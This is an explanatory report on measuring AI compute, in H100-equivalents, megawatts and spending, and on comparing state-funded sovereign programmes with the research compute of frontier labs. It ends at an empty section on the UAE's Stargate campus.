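# Sovereign AI compute programmes compared with the research compute of frontier labs

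## How AI compute is counted and what makes it sovereign

Sovereign AI compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence that a state owns, funds or directs. "Compute" means the capacity of specialised processors, or AI chips, to train and run AI models. The best-known AI chips are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Governments in the Gulf, Europe, Asia and North America now pay for large stocks of these chips, partly to give domestic researchers and firms access to machines they could not buy alone, and partly to depend less on foreign cloud companies. Private companies are building much more capacity at the same time, led by the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and the frontier labs, which develop the most capable models (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence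 Labs and SpaceXAI (xAI)).

Research compute is the part of a lab's capacity used for experiments, data generation and training rather than serving users. The comparison between states and labs matters because research compute limits who can develop a frontier model and who can check the labs' work. *AI Chip Users* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, calls the total capacity for AI research and development a crucial ingredient of progress, along with the size of individual training runs. When a lab reports that a training method or a safety measure still works at full scale, an outsider with a few hundred chips can test it on a small model but must trust the lab about larger ones. But Epoch AI regards the leading Chinese labs as globally competitive on fewer resources, and testing a finished model takes far less compute than training one. A state with a modest stock of chips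 can still do useful evaluation work, though it will struggle to build an equivalent model or rerun the experiments behind it.

### What the chips do

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and an AI chip multiplies and adds such numbers in parallel very quickly. In training, the chips run a batch of data through the model, measure how wrong the output is, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat. Experiments are mostly smaller versions of this process. Researchers train many trial models to choose the data, design and settings for the final training run, which produces the released version. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Most AI chips can be used for training, experiments and inference, so the size of a chip stock is not enough to determine how much research it supports.

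Research on large models needs many chips in one place, because no single chip can hold the model. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, the memory of thirteen H100s, and training needs several times more memory for intermediate results. Engineers therefore split the model and the data across thousands of chips, which must exchange results at every step. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, so builders keep the connections short and fast. Nvidia's recent racks join 72 chips into one unit, and network equipment connects the racks. Ten thousand chips spread across twenty university machine rooms can serve twenty research groups well, but they are much less suited to training one large model than the same number of chips in one hall.

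### Counting chips

Officials state the size of a programme in chips, megawatts, exaflops or money. A chip count is hard to interpret without knowing the model, because chips differ widely in speed. The H20, which Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the H100's calculating speed, while the newer B300 has about two and a half times the H100's. Ten thousand "Nvidia GPUs" could therefore have the combined speed of about 1,500 H100s or about 25,000, depending on the model.

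Packaging also makes GPU counts confusing. A GH200 combines one GPU with one central processor, while a GB200 combines two GPUs with one central processor. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database notes that a GB200 NVL72 rack contains 36 GB200 packages, and therefore 72 GPUs, and that industry sources who write of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that the company had shipped six million GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, up to October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales estimates, he was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each chip, so the number of chips was three million.

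Epoch AI puts different chips on one scale with the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak speed:

H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The divisor is the H100's rating. "8-bit" is the precision of the numbers used in the calculation, and "dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication, including those that involve a zero. For chips that do not support 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. It chose 8 bits because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs use that format. *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists units shipped and H100e for each type of chip, and dividing H100e by units shipped gives most of the factors below.

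| Chip | H100e per GPU | Chip power (watts) | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 400 | Predecessor of the H100 |
| Nvidia H100, H200 | 1.0 | 700 | The H200 has more memory |
| Nvidia GH200 | about 1.0 | varies | One GPU of the H100's generation plus a processor |
| Nvidia B200, GB200 | 2.53 | 1,200 | A GB200 package has two GPUs, so 5.05 |
| Nvidia B300, GB300 | 2.53 | 1,400 | Standalone boards rate about a tenth lower, as with the B200 |
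| AMD MI355X | 2.54 | 1,400 | Nvidia's main rival in chips for general sale |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 0.34 | 400 | Published ratings vary |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 0.77 | 700 | Published ratings vary |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | perhaps 8 to 13 | not settled | Rough inference from a headline rating |

The H100e is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI itself calls it an imperfect proxy in *AI Chip Sales* because a chip's real performance can fall well short of its specification. The measure leaves out memory, so the H200 counts as exactly one H100e even though it has 141 gigabytes against the H100's 80, which helps with large models. It also leaves out networking, so a hundred thousand H100e count the same in one cluster as in fifty small ones, though only the single cluster could train a very large model.

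### Exaflops

An exaflop is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, and a petaflop is a thousandth of that. A figure in either unit means little without the number format. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* explains that formats with more bits are more precise but take more storage and computation. Developers have moved steadily towards fewer bits. *Chip Specifications*, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, rates the same AMD chip, the MI355X, at 2.5 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, 5.0 with 8-bit and 10.1 with 4-bit.

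Sparsity can double the result again. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero if a model has enough zeros in the right places, and manufacturers often quote the speed this would allow, though most training does not benefit. TechRadar's *AMD sheds more light on 128 GPU MI355X DLC rack* (2025) reported 80.5 petaflops at 8 bits for a unit of eight MI355X chips, twice the dense rating, which sparsity would explain.

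One exaflop of dense 8-bit speed equals 505 H100 equivalents (H100e). If the exaflop figure assumes sparsity, it equals 253. If it is a 4-bit figure for GB300 racks, it equals about 165, based on the 1.1 exaflops per 72-chip rack given in Andy Sun's informal trade-show notes. Treating every exaflop as dense 8-bit therefore overstates these systems, but it understates scientific supercomputers, which the standard rankings rate with 64-bit numbers. An exaflop on that scale takes about 15,000 H100s on paper.

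The same notes list a tray of four Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, at 200 petaflops without stating the format. Nvidia's recent headline figures tend to be 4-bit rates. If this one is too, the dense 8-bit rate should be a third to a half of it, judging by the GB300 and the MI355X, so the table gives a wide range. Comparing chips by their 8-bit rate can also understate how fast newer ones are at inference, where 4-bit formats are common. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B300 at one and a half times the 4-bit speed of the B200, although Epoch AI assigns both the same H100e.

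### Megawatts, and the way from power to chips

Data centre developers prefer to announce electrical power, because they must secure it first. The figure may cover the chips alone, all the computing equipment (IT power), or the whole site, including cooling and lighting. Epoch AI estimates IT power at 1.74 times the rated power of the chips, to account for processors, memory, storage and networks. To estimate the power of the whole site, it multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others.

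Industry descriptions commonly put a GB300 rack at about 140 kilowatts, though vendors' ratings differ. Divided among the rack's 72 chips, that is 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for equipment outside the racks, which brings IT power to 2.2 kilowatts per chip, and the site multipliers raise this to between 2.7 and 3.1. An announcement of "100 megawatts" could then mean any of the following.

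| What the 100 MW covers | Kilowatts per chip | GB300 chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1.4 | 71,000 | 181,000 |
| Racks | 1.9 | 51,000 | 130,000 |
| All IT equipment | 2.2 | 45,000 | 114,000 |
| Whole site, efficient cooling (×1.2) | 2.7 | 38,000 | 95,000 |
| Whole site, ordinary cooling (×1.4) | 3.1 | 32,000 | 82,000 |

As a working rule, a megawatt of site power filled with GB300 racks supports 800 to 950 H100e, and a megawatt of IT power supports about 1,100. Applying Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 directly to the chip's 1,400 watts gives a rack of about 154 kilowatts and lowers these results by a tenth, a fair indication of their uncertainty. A sample entry in the documentation of Epoch AI's database, apparently for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, lists 824 megawatts of IT power and 1,018,696 H100e, or about 1,240 per megawatt. The equivalent rule for the B200,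 which uses slightly less power per H100e, gives 1,210. This agreement is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy, because Epoch AI often calculates one quantity from the other.

The compute a megawatt supports depends as much on the chip generation as on what the megawatt measures. For servers with H100s, Epoch AI's *Estimation* page multiplies chip power by 1.82, so a megawatt of IT power supports fewer than 800 of them. For systems several years off, Epoch AI assumes that speed per watt will improve 1.26-fold a year, which doubles the compute per megawatt in three years. A campus that opens in 2029 may therefore hold far more compute than an estimate based on today's chips, so forecasts of its H100e are uncertain. Average power draw is also lower than capacity, at 60 to 80% of it according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers* page.

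### Money

A budget is the least reliable way to estimate compute. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utilities. At that rate, $10 billion buys about 260 megawatts, enough for roughly 120,000 GB300 chips, equivalent to 300,000 H100s. Dividing $10 billion by Epoch AI's price of $43,000 per chip would give nearly twice as many GB300s.

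Even the lower number assumes that the whole sum goes into construction at once. Publicly announced sums are often spread over five or ten years and may include electricity, staff, research grants and money that private partners have only promised. Money spent later buys more compute, because chips become cheaper for the speed they offer. At Epoch AI's prices, an H100e cost $25,000 as an H100 and about $17,000 as a B300. But Epoch AI also estimates that total world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a stock that nobody adds to loses more than two-thirds of its share of the world total in a year, so a capacity figure is of little use without a date.

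### What makes a programme sovereign

Governments use "sovereign" loosely, sometimes for any data centre on national soil. In a stricter sense, a sovereign compute programme is AI compute that a state owns, funds or directs through a ministry, public body, state company or sovereign wealth fund. That compute can be in another country, and a foreign cloud company's data centre in Paris or Tokyo is not French or Japanese state compute just because of its location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has a category for chips that it infers were sold to companies based in China, and warns that the category does not mean ownership by the Chinese government.

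The definition is still broad, and it can make a state's sovereign compute look greater than it is, because it covers a university supercomputer, a subsidy to a private cloud and a wealth fund's stake in a commercial campus. These cases can be distinguished by who owns the chips, who operates them and who uses them. Even among private companies, the owner and the user can be different. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so Epoch AI assigns those chips to cloud companies when it counts by owner and to the labs when it counts by user. Google owns many chips that Google DeepMind cannot use, because Google rents them out or needs them for other products.

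The gap between owning compute and using it can be wider for states. A state company may own a campus whose anchor tenant, the customer whose long contract makes the site financeable, is an American lab. The state then earns rent and may gain some influence, but its own researchers gain little compute. A ministry that pays for time on a private company's chips owns none of them, but its scientists can use them. For carrying out frontier research, who uses the compute matters more than who owns it. Ownership becomes more important if the parties fall out, although an owner who depends on a foreign operator, or on foreign permission to buy the next generation of chips, has less control than ownership implies.

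Capacity is also classed as operating, under construction or announced. Operating capacity consists of chips that are installed, powered and open to users. Delivered chips do not yet count, because installation can take weeks or months. Capacity is under construction when builders are on the site, but it may not be finished on time. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025. Capacity at any earlier stage, from a signed memorandum to an approved budget, is announced. One campus can have capacity at all three stages, and adding them together is the most common way to make a programme look bigger than it is.

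Outsiders can check part of this with satellite images. Epoch AI uses them to find cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, and estimates IT power from the size and number of the cooling units. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, after some tuning of the model on the same data. It expects four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Satellite images are much less useful for identifying who uses a site, since labs and cloud companies often keep their arrangements for a given site secret.

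A comparison of compute must also account for how much of the capacity one project can use. Public programmes usually grant access in GPU-hours, one hour of one chip. A stock of 10,000 chips running continuously yields 87.6 million GPU-hours in a year. A grant of one million GPU-hours keeps 114 chips busy for a year or 1,000 chips for six weeks, and a programme that divides its time among hundreds of applicants may never use its whole machine for one project. Labs concentrate more of their compute on single projects. When Epoch AI launched its data-centre database, it projected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that, if trends held, the largest single training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e.

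## Who holds the world's AI compute and how much labs keep for research

### Who owns the chips

The five hyperscalers own most of the chips that a training run on 2.5 million H100-equivalents (H100e) would need. They owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, so the five companies had about 14 million. Google owned about five million and Meta about 2.3 million.

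Everyone else owned the remaining six million or so, including SpaceXAI, specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, all Chinese buyers and almost every government. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this group, but its total limits how many chips states could have owned at the end of 2025, apart from any whose title a hyperscaler held. The six million also includes the stocks of many private firms.

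Buyers rarely publish chip counts, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold and divides them among the buyers. Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, which was about half through 2025. Financial analysts estimate how much each company contributes. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. Epoch AI averages such figures and divides by 0.88, the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from data centres, which puts Microsoft at about 21% of data-centre revenue.

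Epoch AI checks its estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue against that company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, the portion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI. That seemed wrong to Epoch AI, so it raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. The check works less well for Google and Amazon, because both also buy large numbers of chips of their own design, and Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses. Epoch AI counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's.

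The combined 71% is more certain than any one company's share. Nvidia's statements constrain the total, but the 2025 split between companies extrapolates from analyst estimates made mostly in 2024, and the evidence on Oracle is especially thin. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China. The rule for TPUs will need revising because Broadcom, which makes them with Google, plans to sell some directly to customers such as Anthropic.

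### Why the labs rent

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips, mainly because of the cost. The 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would have cost about $72 billion to build, at the $38 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's cost model. OpenAI's bill for cloud computing that year was $16.3 billion, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A cloud company can buy the chips with borrowed money or profits from its other businesses, then recover the money over a contract of several years. The labs' plans have since grown, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes planned deployments that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, substantially more than the largest labs' current profits.

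OpenAI rents compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave and SpaceXAI as suppliers in 2026. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times (2026), they and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it.

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' chips but must share them with the rest of the business, including the large AI systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see. At Meta, these systems are so profitable that they compete seriously with frontier research for chips.

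### How much compute each lab uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute the five largest labs used in December 2025. The figures combine research, training and inference.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
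| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chip stock and an assumed share for the lab |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A leaked OpenAI estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chip stock and an assumed share for the lab |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Capacity of its known data centres |

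The five labs' medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five labs therefore used between two-fifths and half of the world's operating AI compute. Smaller developers, recommendation systems and models for images, video, biology and robotics probably used much of the rest.

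OpenAI's figure has the best support, because OpenAI is the only one of the five labs to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI has to estimate which chips OpenAI added each year. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match the mix Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier. This implies that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 148 chips of the H100 generation for every 100 of the newer Blackwell generation, plus some older A100s.

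Including its share of the server, network and storage equipment, an H100 needs about 1,453 watts and a Blackwell GB200 about 2,090. A group of 148 H100s and 100 GB200s therefore draws 424 kilowatts. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, so the group has the speed of 401 H100s, or 945 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, 1,900 megawatts supports 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model also includes A100s and allows for rounding and other errors in OpenAI's number, which brings the median to 1.74 million.

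The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment or whole sites, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that they cover only computing equipment. If they cover whole sites, the total for 2025 falls to just over one million H100e. OpenAI's spending gives some support for the higher total. Dividing its rate of cloud spending at the end of 2025 by rental prices at the time gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. These totals exclude the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Those chips might add as much as a quarter, but OpenAI could not redirect them to research.

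The other estimates involve more guesswork. The one for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked, so Epoch AI allows a wide range around the figure. About half of Anthropic's capacity probably consisted of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest, and the result is 865 H100e per megawatt. The size of Project Rainier, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, is consistent with this estimate. It held some 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere.

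Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind starts with the five million H100e that Google owned and assumes that 69% were running. Google's finance chief has said that half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models took 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. DeepMind may therefore have used more compute than OpenAI. For Meta's lab, Epoch AI uses an equivalent share of 52%, which it describes in its documentation as a rough choice.

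### From total compute to research compute

Labs seldom publish how they divide these totals between research and inference. For OpenAI, reported spending offers a way in. It spent about $8 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, which Epoch AI puts at half of its compute bill. Applying that share to its fleet gives:

research compute = compute in use × research share of compute spending

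0.87 million H100e = 1.743 million × 0.5

Halving the ends of the 90% interval gives a range of 0.63 to 1.09 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates a similar figure, about 900,000 H100e. This is the best-documented estimate of any frontier lab's research compute and the most suitable one to compare with public programmes, but it applies only to the end of 2025.

One weakness of this calculation is that it applies a full-year spending split to the stock of chips at the end of the year. OpenAI's fleet grew from 0.39 million to 1.74 million H100e during 2025. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 0.9 million, of which research had about 0.45 million, or roughly 3.9 billion H100-hours over the year. The year-end research figure of 0.87 million suits comparisons with machines installed at the end of 2025, while the average suits comparisons with computing time that a public programme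 granted over the year.

The research share may also have changed during the year. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, so research took nearly three-quarters. If the share was still falling at the end of 2025, it would have been below one-half in December. Each ten-percentage-point change in the share changes the estimate by 0.17 million H100e. The range of 0.63 to 1.09 million reflects only uncertainty about the size of the fleet. It also assumes that a dollar bought as much compute for research as for inference, which would be wrong if OpenAI gave its newest chips mainly to one of them.

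The 2024 figures are approximate because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, with projections for the last quarter. Reports on the documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research expense spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion. On these numbers, OpenAI had about 0.29 million H100e for research at the end of 2024, and its research compute roughly tripled in a year.

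Epoch AI bases its estimate of Anthropic's research compute on reports by The Information that the company spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. From revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, it estimates that inference cost another $2.7 billion. Research therefore took 60% of compute spending, which implies 0.72 million H100e at the end of the year (90% interval 0.51 to 1.04 million).

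Anthropic has since published a prospectus for its stock-market listing, and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* gives $7.3 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025, half a billion more than the earlier total. If the extra spending was all on inference, the research share drops to 56% and the estimate to 0.67 million H100e. If it was all on research, the estimate rises to 0.75 million. The year-end problem is greater for Anthropic than for OpenAI because Anthropic's fleet grew nearly sixfold in 2025.

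DeepMind's research compute is harder to estimate, but it may well have exceeded OpenAI's. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on an expense category that is mainly shared AI research, while OpenAI's entire research and development budget was $19 billion. DeepMind also pays much less for the same amount of compute because it mostly uses Google's own chips. Epoch AI estimates with low confidence that DeepMind had around one million H100e for research.

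SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took 40% of all Google's compute, which would be nearly 1.4 million H100e. Under Epoch AI's median estimate, that leaves only 0.2 million H100e to serve all of DeepMind's models. This is surprisingly little given that Google puts AI answers in its search engine, so one of the two estimates is probably off. For Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, the totals in the table are only upper limits on research compute.

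### What the research compute is for

Final training runs use a small share of a lab's research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that they took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The rest went to experiments at different scales, generating training data with existing models, basic research, and models that OpenAI never released.

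GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, accounts for most of the estimated spending on final training runs. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges imply between 86 million and almost 400 million H100-hours, and a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, although the extremes are unlikely. Even the highest cost would be less than a quarter of the $5 billion spent on research compute, so the finding that most of this spending went to work other than final runs is more certain than the estimate that final runs took 9.6%.

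Chinese developers provide the only comparable figures. MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose their compute spending. Denain and Wu took spending over twelve months, matched it with models released about a quarter later, and estimated the cost of each final run from the number of arithmetic operations it used:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

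Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Nvidia's H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At 25% utilisation and $2.25 per GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations on H800s takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs $2.5 million.

| Company | Spending period | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
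| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. About 40% of its final-run cost comes from its video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu could only estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but this is too low because MiniMax's total still includes the experiments behind them. Denain and Wu also assume different utilisation rates for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error, with 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. This inconsistency could change the estimated cost of models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

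All three figures are shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs would make up a larger share of the calculations performed than of the spending. The shares may also have changed since 2025, as reinforcement learning and automated research have grown, and none of the figures covers 2026. Denain and Wu expected further evidence from the stock-market listings of OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic, but the compute total that newspapers reported from Anthropic's prospectus combines research with serving customers.

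Because a final run takes only a small share of development compute, a country with less compute could reproduce a model for a fraction of its original development cost if it knew in advance which methods work and skipped many of the failed experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

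The Chinese companies' budgets also give a lower reference point than those of the leading American labs. At $2 per chip-hour, Z.ai's $216 million would rent about 12,000 H100-class chips for a year, and MiniMax's $141 million about 8,000. Z.ai's figure excludes hardware it owns. Compute on that scale supported serious model development in 2025, but both companies could learn from what the larger labs had already tried.

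### The yardstick in late 2026

A figure for December 2025 is already well out of date. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same spending figure in court testimony. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI collected in May put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts.

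If OpenAI reaches 5 to 6 gigawatts with Nvidia's GB300 chips, it will have between 5.3 and 6.4 million H100e. Epoch AI expects roughly fourfold growth, which would give seven million. The planned spending of $50 billion is compatible with these totals. Long contracts cost about $1.34 per H100e-hour in late 2025, and rental prices have risen by about 30% since. At the higher price, $50 billion would pay for 3.3 million H100e running all year, close to the 3.4 million average for a fleet growing at a constant rate from 1.74 million to six million.

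The share of compute that goes to research is the least certain part of this estimate. If research still takes half, OpenAI will have up to 3.5 million H100e for it at the end of 2026. If research takes a third, the lower estimate of the fleet leaves 1.8 million. OpenAI's research compute is therefore likely to be between two and four times the 2025 yardstick, but this range depends on a forecast of capacity and an assumed research share.

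Anthropic's accounts show how quickly estimates of the split between research and serving customers can go out of date. Hindustan Times reported revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and a compute and infrastructure bill of $8.95 billion, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. At Anthropic's 2025 margin of 40%, serving customers would have cost $9.8 billion, more than the whole bill. Its inference costs must therefore have fallen relative to revenue, so its 2025 research share of about 60% is not a reliable guide to 2026.

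Anthropic's overall growth is clearer. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, in a November 2026 summary, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate close to $40 billion. That would rent about 2.6 million H100e at the price used above. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

The world total has grown more slowly than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity had increased 2.6-fold in a year. Still, Broadcom shipped two million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI's fleet nine months earlier.

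### The largest sites

A lab can't easily use more chips on one model than its largest site holds. At the end of 2025, Project Rainier in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e, while SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites in Memphis, Tennessee, together had around 550,000. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first among operating AI data centres, at about 946 megawatts. If GB300 chips filled that capacity, the site would hold between 0.76 and 1.04 million H100e, depending on whether the 946 megawatts include cooling. Epoch AI reported in May that SpaceXAI was aiming for 1.4 million.

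In 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent some of this compute to Anthropic. The deal covers all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, about twice what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

### Research agents

Labs now give some of their research compute to AI agents, programs that write code and run experiments with limited supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users each exceeded $7,000. Agents worked a combined 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour.

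OpenAI did not convert these amounts into chips. At the rental price used above, $600 a day would pay for about 14 H100e around the clock, and $7,000 for about 170. Customer prices normally include a profit margin, so the agents probably used fewer. A thousand people at the median rate would use fewer than 15,000 H100e, a small part of OpenAI's research compute, though the heaviest users would raise the average considerably. The estimates also exclude the experiments the agents start, which may need far more chips than the agents themselves.

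Agent use is growing fast enough for that share to become large. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. At that pace it would grow sixteenfold in four months, though a lab with a fixed number of chips would have to take the chips for agents from experiments or customers.

OpenAI's researchers readily moved compute between projects after the company restricted work on its Astra model on August 7 because of the model's possible cyberattack capabilities. In the following week, according to OpenAI, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

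## The United Arab Emirates: G42 and Stargate UAE

OpenAI rents its compute mostly from American companies, but it also plans to rent some in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42, an AI and cloud company that the country's national security adviser controls, is building a data centre there called Stargate UAE, mainly for OpenAI. The project fits the broad definition of sovereign compute because it has state funding and a senior official's backing. How much of it Emirati researchers can use depends on the partners' contracts and on American export rules.

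### The campus and the cluster

Press reports often confuse Stargate UAE with the much larger UAE-US AI Campus, a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres that the two countries' presidents unveiled on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus on ten square miles in Abu Dhabi, power it with nuclear, solar and gas plants, and operate it with several American companies.

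Stargate UAE is the first cluster on that campus and has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt. OpenAI named G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as its partners in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published a week after the presidents' ceremony, and expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The name causes confusion because Stargate is also OpenAI's data-centre programme in the United States. Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026) also applies the name to the whole campus, calling it a "5-GW Stargate UAE campus".

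That article reports that the credit-rating agency S&P expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to add a combined 2 to 3 gigawatts of IT power by 2030, so S&P evidently does not expect the 5-gigawatt campus to be finished by then. Power could be one constraint, since the full campus might draw as much as a quarter of current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

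### G42, Khazna and MGX

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Its board members include Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. Microsoft, Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake own minority stakes.

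Mubadala got its stake in G42 by handing over two companies, according to *Mubadala takes stake in G42*, a report from the Emirati state news agency, WAM. One of them, Khazna Data Centres, is now developing Stargate UAE. Mubadala and G42 founded MGX, which invests in data centres, semiconductors and AI companies and aims to manage $100 billion. *MGX Fund Management Limited*, a page on the little-known website Ithildin, cites an American regulatory filing that traces Mubadala's ownership to the Abu Dhabi government.

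G42 is closely tied to the state, but it isn't a government department. American export rules list it separately from UAE government agencies, and its foreign shareholders may soon hold a majority. The state's influence doesn't give a ministry or a university any right to use G42's chips.

### Who builds, owns, operates and uses Stargate UAE

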